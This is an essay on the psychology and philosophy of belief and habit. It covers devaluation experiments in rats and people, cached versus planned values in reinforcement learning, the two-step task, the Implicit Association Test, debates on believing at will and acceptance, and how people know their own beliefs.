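Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that experiments of this kind could show whether an animal's action should be explained in terms of belief. They restated the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away* (1995), where they require evidence that the action results from a rational combination of a desire and an "instrumental belief", a belief about what the action brings about. A rat's pressing therefore has to change both when the rat stops wanting the food and when pressing stops producing it. Blaisdell uses the same two conditions to define goal-directed action.

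A pigeon's pecking fails the second test. Pigeons peck at a small light that regularly signals food. If the experimenter then makes any peck at the light cancel the food, a bird that pecked because it believed that pecking brought food should learn to stop. The pigeon stops only temporarily. Its pecks cancel the food, so the light no longer signals food and the bird loses interest. Once it stops pecking, food follows the light again, and the pecking returns. One pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

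Allen and Bekoff had objected that occasional success might sustain the belief. Chicks approaching a food bowl in a similar experiment still got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the cycle, because the pecking returns after trials in which the bird got food without pecking, and those trials are evidence against the belief that pecking brings food.

The reply is convincing about the pecking, but the pigeon might still believe that food is coming whenever the light is on, which is a belief about the world and not about its own actions. Heyes and Dickinson would ask how anyone could know this. They doubt that we could tell whether even a bee's "cognitive map" is a belief unless it controls behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. Their criterion is strict because people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even when a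 sunflower turns towards the sun, and a useful criterion must rule out some cases.

The criterion can also give the wrong answer. Switching rats from hunger to thirst changes what they do only if they have previously tasted the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who expected thirst alone to change how much rats want sugar solution might conclude from their unchanged behaviour that no desire was involved. Heyes and Dickinson accept that a negative result may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. A negative result also applies only to the action tested. An overtrained rat's reluctance to eat the food is a sign that it knows the food is bad, even though its pressing gives no sign of this.

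### Cached and planned values

Two computations make the difference precise. In the first, the agent stores a single number for each action, called its cached value, *Q*, and corrects it each time it performs the action:

> *Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward that has just followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that determines how far *Q* moves towards *r*. The agent keeps no record of what the reward was. In the second computation, the agent works out a planned value when it is about to act:

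> planned value = the sum, over possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (current value of the outcome)

Suppose pressing a lever brings food with probability 0.9, and food is worth 1 to the rat and nothing is worth 0. The planned value of pressing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. After long training, the cached value will also be close to 0.9, because that is the average reward. A rat that plans and a rat that relies on cached values will therefore behave alike.

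The experimenter now makes the food disgusting, so its value falls from 1 to 0. The planned value drops at once to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0. The cached value stays near 0.9 because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since the food went bad. It falls only as the rat presses and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls to 0.81 after one press and 0.73 after two, and takes 21 presses to fall below 0.1. The early part of the test matters most because either rat would stop pressing after long enough without food.

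Researchers call learning by cached values "model-free" and planning "model-based", because only planning uses a model of what leads to what. When a reward comes several steps after an action, the model-free learner must also credit the action for the situation it leads to. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the correction to the action's cached value *Q* then depends on the reward *r* plus the cached value of the next step, minus the current *Q*.

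The planned value is calculated from two separate numbers: the probability of food (0.9), which is something like a belief, and the food's value (1), which is something like a desire. The cached value is a single number that doesn't separate the two, so a cached 0.9 could equally well come from a lever that always delivers food worth 0.9. It carries information about the world, because it reflects how rewarding pressing has been, but the rat can't use it to work out what the lever delivers or whether to press after a large meal. If belief is a many-sided disposition, as Ryle held, this limited use is a good reason to hesitate before calling the cached value a belief that pressing brings food.

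### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) looked for both computations in 17 volunteers, who played a gambling game with 201 trials. On each trial, a player first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On that screen, the player chose between two further symbols and might win money. The 70/30 odds stayed fixed, but the chances of winning on the second choice drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

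Model-free players and planners respond differently when the first choice has its less likely result. Suppose the left symbol leads to the blue screen 70% of the time and to the green screen otherwise, while the right symbol does the reverse. A player chooses left, lands on green by chance, and wins. The win raises the cached value of choosing left, so a model-free player becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner instead becomes more likely to choose right, because the right symbol is the better way to reach green. If the win makes the green screen seem worth 0.2 more, the planned value of the right symbol rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while the planned value of the left symbol rises by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

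The players' choices showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, as model-free learning predicts, but this tendency also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. When the researchers fitted a model that mixed cached and planned values, the median weights were 61% for cached values and 39% for planned ones.

These figures are weights in a model, so they don't mean that people made 61% of their choices from habit. The weights varied from person to person, and they may also partly reflect how much effort seemed worthwhile, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that players had no incentive to plan in the original version of the game. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, reflected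 both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each player's choices. The scans did not reveal two neatly separate systems, although many researchers had expected activity in this region to follow cached values only.

The task is also limited as evidence about belief, because it shows only what information a choice drew on, which may be much less than the player had. A player who keeps choosing left after the lucky win may still know that the right symbol usually leads to green.

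### Can practice make people inflexible?

The two-step task involves no long-practised action, so it is not a direct test of habit. The obvious experiment would be to repeat with people what worked with rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that they had done so. After one day of pressing keys for two snacks, people pressed less for a snack that they had just eaten their fill of, but after three days of practice they were less sensitive to the change. De Wit and colleagues then made five attempts to produce habits by long practice, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment:

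| Task | People | Practice compared | What lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Shocks to one wrist, after experimenters disconnected the electrodes |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Noise in one ear, after experimenters removed the earpiece |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Two of the four kinds of coin |
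| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | The snack people had just eaten their fill of |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | The snack people had just eaten their fill of |

In all five experiments, people responded less for outcomes that had lost their value. In the shock experiment, they responded an average of 74% less to the harmless cue, but only 2% less to the cue that still threatened a shock. But longer practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any experiment. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if practice made no difference to flexibility as if it did.

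In the Amsterdam study, people with three days of practice agreed more strongly than those with one day that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were no less flexible. This is only one item on a short questionnaire, but it fits Hertzberg's driver better than Ryle's picture of blind habit, which assumes that inattention and rigidity go together.

De Wit and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. Three days may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them. The test could not detect this, because it measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless reward may have a strong habit or weak control, and someone who stops may have a habit but enough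 control to override it.

Two later groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also failed to reproduce the effect of longer practice. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day, so both groups suggested instead that the task may produce habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these participants still wanted the snack, since nobody had to eat it on the spot and a person who felt full might sensibly earn some for later. To test this, the researchers used money instead of food. They trained 107 students for one or three days and then told them that one of the two outcomes would now lose them money. Longer practice again made no difference, but most students stopped responding for the bad outcome. Those who continued were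 more likely to be people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly or who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link to failed devaluation when they reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera.

Chisholm's difficulty therefore applies to this test too. Continued pressing may come from a habit or from a sensible plan based on a desire or belief the experimenter didn't know about.

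Another test delivers the reward whether or not the person responds, so that responding becomes pointless. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test revealed no habits after three days of training either. A game described in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude between a third and a half of the players. Nobody has yet compared the game's results with those of other habit tests.

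The clearest success with devaluation came from *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which used a mobile phone app in people's daily lives. Longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the more engaged users were more likely to stay flexible, even though they had more practice and more rewards. The study also found that people who relied more on model-free learning were *more* goal-directed, and de Wit and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which model-free learning was unrelated to devaluation. Cached values explain the overtrained rat well, but a high model-free score in the two-step task does not identify a person with strong habits.

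Habits are easier to find where people have had years to form them. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much they ate. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the difference was the cue.

### Answering before there is time to think

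If people form habits and then override them, hurrying people should expose the habits. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had 22 people learn which of four keys went with each of four unfamiliar letters and practise for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people learned the new rule in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old rule, so by this measure they had no habit.

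Next, the participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The researchers varied when the letter appeared, giving people between 0 and 1.2 seconds to prepare. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people guessed. With between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for a swapped letter, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible, the share of trials on which people pressed the old key was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

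Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses. When a person sees the letter, the old response is ready first, and the new one replaces it slightly later. The person makes whichever response is ready when the hand moves. Someone who always waits long enough can therefore have a habit that never affects what they do. In this respect a habit resembles Ryle's dispositions, though the researchers describe it as both a tendency and an event inside the person, the preparation of a movement. In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days. They made the old response more often under time pressure, but under the model this could be because they prepared it faster, so it need not mean that the habit itself had grown stronger.

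All the participants had shown that they knew the new rule by getting each letter right five times in a row. Someone who followed the old rule at 0.4 seconds and the new one at 0.8 is better described as not yet using that knowledge to guide their hand than as changing their belief in between. A hurried error is good evidence of a habit but weak evidence of what the person believes.

Adding time pressure has not made the devaluation test work as a measure of habit. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training (1,440 trials) in a game about contacting organisations by phone or bicycle, then tested both under time pressure. For 28 people, they reversed some of the correct responses, much as Hardwick had done. The rate of old responses in this group fell by 28 percentage points from the shortest preparation time to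 the longest. For 29 others, they made one of the two rewards undesirable. These people pressed slightly more for the unwanted reward when they had more time, though most of the increase disappeared when two participants who had done the opposite of the instructions were excluded. A measure that also took account of how often people pressed for the reward they still wanted showed a weak trend in the opposite direction.

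After a reversal, people have to replace one movement with another, whereas after devaluation they only have to hold back. To hold back correctly, though, they have to remember which organisation leads to which reward, and many had begun to forget. In the devaluation group, average scores on a test of this knowledge fell from 93% at the start to 79% just before the final test, and those who remembered less tended to press more indiscriminately. Some apparent habits may therefore have been mistakes about which organisation led to which reward.

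### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists also use speed to study attitudes. The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, measures how easily a person sorts things when two categories share a key. In one of the original versions, a person sorts words that appear one at a time on a screen. In one round, the person presses the left key for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are slower when insects share a key with pleasant words, which suggests that they associate pleasantness more strongly with flowers than with insects.

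The usual score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first arrangement and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5. The score is meant to measure what psychologists call an implicit attitude, an evaluation or association inferred from automatic responses rather than from what a person says. People taking the test aren't asked their opinion of flowers, and they find it hard to control the result while answering quickly.

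A reliable test gives similar results when people take it again. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai put the average correlation between one sitting and the next at about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores from different parts of the same sitting correlate at about 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, people who score far above average once will, on average, score only half as far above it the next time. Researchers can still compare the averages of large groups, but a single score is weak evidence about any one person.

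Even a perfectly reliable score would not show which proposition, if any, a person believes. Suppose a skater responds quickly when "ice" shares a key with "danger". She may believe that the ice is dangerous, but the two words could be linked just as strongly if she had read a hundred warning signs that she considers absurdly cautious, or if she once believed that the ice was dangerous and has since learned otherwise. The test also never changes the consequences of a response, so unlike devaluation, it cannot show whether an action depends on what the person expects it to achieve.

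## How far can people control what they believe?

Hardwick's volunteers had learned the new rule, but they still pressed the old key when they had to hurry. Knowing that a response is wrong does not always stop people from making it. People's control over their beliefs is limited in a different way. Most people can raise an arm for a reward, but someone offered a thousand pounds in June to believe that today is Christmas Day cannot believe it just by deciding to.

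Bribes and threats can change beliefs indirectly. In *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines threatening to kick someone on both shins unless they stop believing that he is incapable of making threats. This might well work, but only because the threat is itself evidence that he can make them. Pascal advised people who wanted to become Christians to keep pious company and pray, so that belief would follow from what they did. Bennett asked whether anyone could do what philosophers call believing at will, which is acquiring a belief simply because it would be useful to have, with no new evidence and no intermediate step.

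### Williams's argument

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1970) that nobody could do it. Most people can't blush at will either, but Williams thought this was only an accident of how we are made, since we can imagine someone who blushes as easily as the rest of us hold our breath. He thought the obstacle to believing at will lay in what a belief is. Beliefs "aim at truth", because to believe something is to take it to be true. Bright (2010), in *Belief and Responsibility*, sets out the main argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

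1. Nobody can hold a belief while knowing, or even suspecting, that they acquired it at will.
2. So everyone must think that they acquired none of their beliefs at will.
3. To be able to believe at will, a person must know that they have this ability.
4. Nobody can know this while thinking that none of their beliefs came about in this way.
5. So nobody can believe at will.

To see the appeal of the first step, suppose a woman makes herself believe her brother is innocent because the belief comforts her. If she remembers doing this, she knows she would believe it whether or not he was innocent. It is hard to see how she could go on taking it to be true.

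Bennett's reply, the best-known objection, is a story about a community called Credam. Its members occasionally think it would be good to believe something they don't believe, and then will themselves to believe it. This works only for propositions they already thought had some evidence in their favour, and they immediately forget what they have done. If someone later tells a Credamite where the belief came from, he either rejects the explanation or accepts it and usually loses the belief. Once the belief has gone, he remembers willing himself to have it. Every Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes believes at will, though he can never identify any belief he now holds as one he willed.

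The story shows that the second step does not follow from the first. People who type know that they make mistakes they haven't noticed, though nobody can point to a mistake and truly say "I haven't noticed this one." Bennett adds that the argument would rule out too much. The woman is disturbed that her belief didn't come from evidence, and she would be just as disturbed if she had paid a hypnotist to produce it, yet Williams thought that hypnosis could produce beliefs.

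Bennett did not think Credam was really possible. He agreed with Williams that something about belief rules out believing at will, but admitted he had failed to work out what it was.

### Settling a question and managing a mind

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) offers an explanation based on the questions that reasons bear on. For example, a butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he committed a murder. Suppose that your life depends on giving convincing testimony that he is innocent, and that you are a terrible liar. You then have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but it bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. If you find the evidence about revenge convincing, you thereby believe that the butler did it, whereas finding the reason about your life convincing only amounts to believing that it would be useful to think him innocent.

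People control their beliefs by settling questions about what is true. A traveler who thinks the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes learns that she must leave at rush hour, reconsiders, and concludes that it will take longer. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. Once the traveler reaches that conclusion, she already believes it, whereas someone who decides to change her shoes still has to change them.

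People can also act on their own minds much as they act on ordinary objects, by doing something that will have the effect they want. Hieronymi calls this managerial control. For example, a man who can't sleep because he is worried about whether his friends got home through a storm can call them. His wish to sleep is a reason to call, but only what he learns from the call can settle whether they are safe. In principle, he could also take a pill that made him believe they were safe and forget taking it.

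On this account, the Credamites are managing their minds, though unusually fast. Hieronymi's later paper *Believing at Will* (2009) compares them to someone who can make soup just by deciding to. This power would make soup-making easier, but no more voluntary than it is for a cook who has to chop vegetables. Actions and beliefs differ in which questions a person has to answer for. When a woman explains why she is raising her arm, the reasons she gives are also her reasons for intending to raise it. A Credamite can explain that he made himself believe that his brother is innocent because the belief comforts him. But once he has the belief, he also has to answer for whether his brother *is* innocent, and the comfort it brings doesn't answer that question. So the belief is a product of his action, not the action itself.

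This explains well why a belief cannot be an action done for its benefits. But it does not rule out minds that work as Bennett's story describes, so a creature might still be able to acquire a comforting belief instantly and without evidence.

Bright thinks that philosophers have conceded too much to Williams, and that people directly control many of their beliefs. Bright argues that although we cannot believe what we find wholly implausible, we also cannot bring ourselves to do what we find utterly abhorrent, and nobody concludes from this that we lack control over our actions. We also seldom form a conscious intention to believe something, but a quarterback controls his throw to his third receiver without having time to form one. Bennett had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that reasons limit both what we do and what we believe, but that actions are voluntary because they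 respond to inducements, and beliefs seem not to. Much of what Bright defends is the ability to weigh evidence and reach a conclusion, which Hieronymi also counts as a real form of control. They disagree mainly about how closely it resembles control over action.

### The nervous passenger

Suppose a woman who has always been afraid of flying reads the accident statistics and concludes that flying is safe. She would sincerely tell anyone that it is, but she still grips the armrest when the plane accelerates down the runway.

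Her judgement that flying is safe is under her evaluative control. If she learned that the figures left out half the accidents, she would reconsider, and might conclude that flying was dangerous. Her grip is not a conclusion, so she can't loosen it by reconsidering the evidence. Rereading the statistics in her seat may confirm her judgement without loosening her grip. To change the habit, she has to manage it as she would someone else's, for example by taking a series of short flights while holding a book in both hands.

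Hieronymi claims that no one could answer yes to the question whether something is so and yet be prevented from believing it. That seems right if "believing" means judging. It is less clear if Ryle was right that believing also includes being disposed to act, imagine and feel in certain ways, because the passenger has settled the question but still lacks some of those dispositions. Hieronymi allows, in a note, that an irrational person may have to bring herself to believe *fully* something she already thinks true. On Ryle's view, the passenger may still have to do this, and most of it is managerial work.

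She does have one more kind of control, because she can let go once she notices her hand. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, argues that this is what makes a habit different from a reflex. Pollard defines habitual action as behaviour that a person has repeated, that is automatic, meaning it involves no deliberation or trying, and that is still under the person's control. A heartbeat is repeated and automatic too, but nobody can decide to stop it, or to stop their leg from kicking when a doctor taps the knee. We can override a habit on a particular occasion, for a good reason or on a whim, and Pollard thinks this is why we are responsible for what we do from habit. A British driver who keeps driving on the left after leaving the ferry at Calais can't escape blame by saying that it is a habit.

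Ryle said that someone acting from pure habit does not act on purpose. Pollard agrees that we often have no reason in mind when we act from habit, but denies that this makes the action irrational or something that merely happens to us.

The driver at Calais shows that a person can control an action without having chosen it at that moment, though the control depends on noticing in time. Hieronymi borrows a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, by which an action is intentional under a description if "why are you doing that?" applies as a request for the person's reasons. If a neighbour asks the passenger why she is gripping the armrest, she may truthfully reply that she didn't know she was, in which case the question doesn't apply. It does apply if she keeps gripping after that. She might also want her pulse to slow, but her racing pulse is more like Pollard's heartbeat than the driver's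 steering.

### Do attempts to change automatic responses last?

Letting go once does not remove the habit. Psychologists have studied more lasting change mainly in implicit attitudes, often using the Implicit Association Test. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai and colleagues (2016) tested eight brief procedures for weakening an automatic preference for White over Black people, plus a sham procedure that told people how to fake the test. In one of the eight, people read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. In another, they rehearsed a plan to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face.

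Across two experiments with 6,321 participants, all nine procedures immediately reduced the measured preference, but none had a detectable effect when people retook the test several hours to several days later. The procedures also did not change the racial preferences that people reported. Since the sham worked as well at first, a lower score straight after a procedure may not show that an association has weakened, even for a few minutes.

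Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants using network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures that no single study had tested against each other. The effects on implicit measures were often weaker than 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Procedures that repeatedly paired concepts, gave people a goal or taxed their mental resources changed implicit measures the most, and those that induced a mood or a sense of threat changed them the least. The true effects may be even smaller, because the researchers found signs of bias in the published results. Changes in behaviour were trivial, and changes in implicit measures did not explain them.

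These results suggest that it is hard to retrain an automatic response in an afternoon. They are much weaker evidence about what a determined person could do over months, because most of the studies used a single short session and looked only for short-term change. The experimenters also chose the procedures, whereas the passenger would be working on a response she wants to lose.

### Acceptance

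Before she was convinced that flying was safe, the passenger could have decided to treat it as safe for the purposes of work, because her job required it. She could have booked flights, planned meetings around them and told nervous colleagues not to worry, all while still thinking that flying was dangerous. Philosophers call this acceptance, a voluntary policy of treating a proposition as true. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts it with belief, which Cohen regards as involuntary, and discusses which of the two a jury's verdict should express. A juror who privately feels sure that the defendant did it may still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that he did not, because the admissible evidence falls short of proof.

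Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, even when the evidence is the same in both. He denies that this is mere supposition or pretence, since people plan and act on what they accept.

People can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's example of someone about to climb a ladder. They may believe that the ladder is stable, but because a fall would be serious and checking ladders is a good general policy, they don't accept that it is stable until they have checked. An onlooker who saw them shake the ladder might wrongly conclude that they doubted its stability.

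The opposite mistake, taking acceptance for belief, is easier to make. At work, the passenger who merely accepts that flying is safe asserts it, draws conclusions from it and relies on it in her plans. That covers most of the theoretical side of Ryle's list and much of the practical side, so people who met her only at work could not tell her policy from a belief. The difference might show at home, if she refused to let her children fly to their grandparents or was not at all surprised to hear of a crash.

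Confusing the two can also make belief look more voluntary than it is. Bennett suggests that when Newman called assent a free act, and Descartes wrote that we are free to withhold assent in doubtful matters, they were describing an intellectual act and not how likely something seemed to them. Bennett's example is a fair lottery with a thousand entrants. A sensible person gives each entrant a 0.999 chance of losing, but does not accept that each one will lose, because that would imply that nobody will win. The person can choose whether to accept that a particular entrant will lose, but not how likely it seems.

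### Judging other people's control

Many people who are not philosophers think that belief is voluntary. *Choosing and Refusing* reports seven experiments on such everyday judgements and presents the results as strong evidence that voluntary belief is at least conceptually possible. But in another seven studies, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) found that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they have over their own. People judged this of strangers and of those close to them, and of people who agreed with them as well as people who did not. A wish to look good did not seem to explain the difference.

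Cusimano and Goodwin trace the difference to what people think about when they answer. When asked whether they could give up one of their own beliefs, people tend to think of the evidence for it, which seems to leave them no choice. But they assume other people can revise their beliefs fairly easily. A husband may therefore feel that his wife could stop believing that flying is dangerous if she tried, while feeling that he has to believe it is safe because of the accident figures. If people overestimate each other's control, their everyday judgements are poor evidence that anyone can believe at will. But the studies measured how much control people think they have, and people could be wrong about their own minds too.

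## How do people know what they believe?

A person can find out whether they *believe* it is raining in the same way they find out whether it is raining, by looking out of the window. The philosopher Gareth Evans drew attention to this in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He said that to answer whether you think there will be a third world war, you must attend to the same things as you would to answer whether there will be one. Philosophers call belief "transparent" because, as Gertler (2011) explains in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, the believer looks through it to the part of the world it is about.

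It is puzzling that this works. Troop movements are evidence about whether there will be a war, but as the Blog of the APA (2025) points out, they don't seem to be evidence about anyone's mind. Alex Byrne's solution, which Gertler sets out in order to criticise it, is that people follow a rule:

> If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

To follow the rule, a person has to judge that it is raining before concluding that they believe it is, so the conclusion must be true. Even if the water on the window comes from a sprinkler, a person who takes it for rain still believes it is raining. The rule is useless for finding out what anyone else believes, which fits the idea that people have a special way of knowing their own beliefs. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* offers a different solution, in which nobody has to infer a fact about their mind from a fact about the weather,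 because a single mental act is both the judgement that it is raining and the attribution of that belief to oneself.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran was more interested in what transparency shows about being a rational agent. On his account, a woman who says she believes there will be a war commits herself to the claim that there will be one. She can speak with authority about her belief because it is up to her to settle what she believes by weighing the evidence, not because she is good at observing her own mind.

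### Now, or all along?

"Do I believe that there will be a war?" can be a question about what I already believed before considering it, or about what I believe now, as I answer it. Shah and Velleman draw this distinction in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) and compare the question to asking people whether they intend to vote. Someone who had given the election no thought can decide on the spot and truthfully say yes, but only if the questioner wants to know what they intend now.

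Someone who considers whether there will be a war usually forms a belief about it if they didn't already have one. Considering the question is therefore a good way to find out what they believe now, but a poor way to find out what they believed a minute ago. Gertler compares it to answering the question "Are your toes wiggling?" by trying to wiggle them. The answer will be yes whether or not they were wiggling when the question was asked.

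Shah and Velleman suggest that people can also find out what they already believed by asking themselves the question and noticing the first answer that comes to mind. They must do this without reasoning, because reasoning might change the belief. Shah and Velleman admit that the first answer can mislead, as Tom's would have when he set off for his office without his keys.

Gertler considers a third method, which lets a person reason, but only from information they already have. This could reveal a tacit belief, such as the belief that there are no bicycles on the moon. Looking out of the window to see whether it is raining would not be allowed, since it might create a belief that the person was only disposed to form.

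Gertler argues that someone who follows this restriction is no longer looking outward. She compares them to a diner trying to see in a mirror who is sitting behind them. Turning round would show who it is, but not whether the diner could recognise them in the mirror. One might object that a person thinking about bicycles on the moon is still thinking about the moon and not about their own mind. Gertler answers that Evans and Moran claimed more than this. Evans said that we use whatever procedure we have for answering the question about the world, and for rain that includes looking out of the window. Her criticism succeeds against what Evans wrote, but it does not rule out the more modest claim that people learn many of their standing beliefs by thinking about the world with their eyes shut.

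### Nick and the salt

Gertler's main example is Nick, who was brought up to believe that spilling salt brings bad luck unless you immediately drop a pinch over your shoulder. As an adult, he has concluded that this is pure superstition. But whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and a compulsion to drop a few grains over his shoulder. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual.

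Suppose someone asks Nick whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck. If he uses the transparency method, he considers whether it does, remembers how often people spill salt and come to no harm, and answers that he doesn't believe it. But he could also picture salt falling from a shaker in his hand, without considering whether spilling it is unlucky. He would then feel dread and a strong urge to reach for a pinch, and might conclude that he still believes spilling salt brings bad luck.

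In defense of transparency, Byrne suggested to Gertler that the method gives the right answer, because Nick does believe that spilling salt is harmless. He says so, and he might argue the point with superstitious relatives. Gertler accepts this, but thinks Nick *also* believes that it is dangerous, and that the method cannot reveal this second belief. A defender could deny that Nick's dread and his ritual amount to a belief, since they don't respond to what he knows. Gertler replies that people often keep believing things after learning that they had no good grounds for them.

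Another reply is that people like Nick are unusual, and that a method can give knowledge if it usually works. Shah and Velleman discuss a traveller much like the nervous passenger, who judges that the plane will not crash but still believes that it will. They attribute this to a phobia, so in their view the traveller's rationality has failed. This seems the best defence, since someone who judges that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark rarely has habits that suggest otherwise. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether they are like Nick, because the method gives the same confident answer either way.

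Considering a question can also change the belief it is about. Gertler cites work by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993) on people's feelings about their partners. People who reflect on why they feel as they do tend to think of reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the real causes of their feelings. They then often change their attitude to fit the reasons. An interviewer who asks for someone's reasons before asking what they believe may therefore get an honest report of a belief that the person formed only while answering the first question.

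### Learning about oneself as others do

Nick's exercise with the imaginary salt shaker resembles Ryle's general view of self-knowledge. Ryle held that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others, by noticing what they do, say and feel. The amount of evidence differs, but people don't always have the advantage in judging themselves. Nick is present every time he spills salt, and only he knows what he silently tells himself, but a friend might notice sooner that he looks anxious whenever he passes the salt.

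This seems wrong about ordinary cases, since people can usually say what they think without studying their own behaviour. Ryle had a partial answer. A referee following a match knows what rulings to give, so he can also tell journalists what is happening without first studying his rulings. In the same way, people who are paying attention to what they are doing can describe it if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ryle did not treat every statement about oneself as a report. If someone says "I feel depressed" in a depressed voice to a sympathetic friend, the remark is part of their moping, and it would make no sense to reply "How do you know?" One could treat "I think there will be a war" in the same way. People who believe there will be a war tend to say this, and they don't first need evidence that they believe it, just as a skater doesn't need evidence that he believes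 the ice is thin before warning a friend about it.

Moran agrees that people can learn about their beliefs by observing themselves, but he thinks something has gone wrong if they can learn about them only in this way. Webber (2015), in *Habituation and First-Person Authority*, discusses Moran's example of a woman in psychoanalysis whose own words and behaviour convince her that she believes a sibling has betrayed her. But when she asks herself whether the sibling *did* betray her, her answer is no, or she can't tell. She knows about her belief only from this evidence, as her analyst does. Moran thinks that if her mind were working normally, her judgement that there was no betrayal would have replaced the belief.

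Webber denies that normal minds work like this, starting with desires. Moran distinguishes desires that depend on a person's reasons, such as wanting to change jobs, from "brute" desires such as hunger, which come and go whatever the person thinks. Webber describes someone who decided years ago to become an academic philosopher and has made many choices and sacrifices for it. Then they learn how scarce and bureaucratic the jobs are, and decide to do something else. They are sure that leaving was right, but may still envy a friend who stayed. Their lingering desire for an academic career came from reasoning, unlike hunger, but years of acting on it have made it hard to reason away. They also seem to know that they have it without inferring it from their behaviour, so this self-knowledge is neither of the kinds that Moran describes.

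To support this, Webber cites an experiment in which people gave their opinion of Greenpeace and had a chance to donate to it a week later. The first opinion predicted who would donate only among people with strong attitudes, who generally gave the same opinion again afterwards. Among people with weak attitudes, the second opinion matched whether they had just donated. They seem to have worked out an opinion each time from whatever came to mind. If so, transparency works best for attitudes that people make up on the spot, and less well for those that have become ingrained over time.

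Webber is more cautious about belief. The main evidence is that when people have to decide very quickly whether a man is holding a gun, they more often mistake a harmless object for a gun if he is Black, even if they reject the stereotype. Webber argues that this mistake comes from a belief, which has become resistant to judgement through repeated exposure to the stereotype. Someone who thinks beliefs must respond to judgement would call it an association instead, and the experiments cannot settle which description is right. Webber's argument about desire does not depend on this, and it is enough to show that Moran's account does not cover everything he meant it to.

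### Is there always a belief to discover?

Gertler and Webber both assume there is usually a fact about what a person already believed, even if it is hard to find out. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, doubt this. They quote John Searle's description of a common picture in which unconscious mental states are like fish deep in the sea that keep the same shape when they surface. Crane and Farkas accept that unconscious states are real and dispose people to think, feel and act in various ways, but they deny that these dispositions always divide neatly into separate beliefs, desires and preferences.

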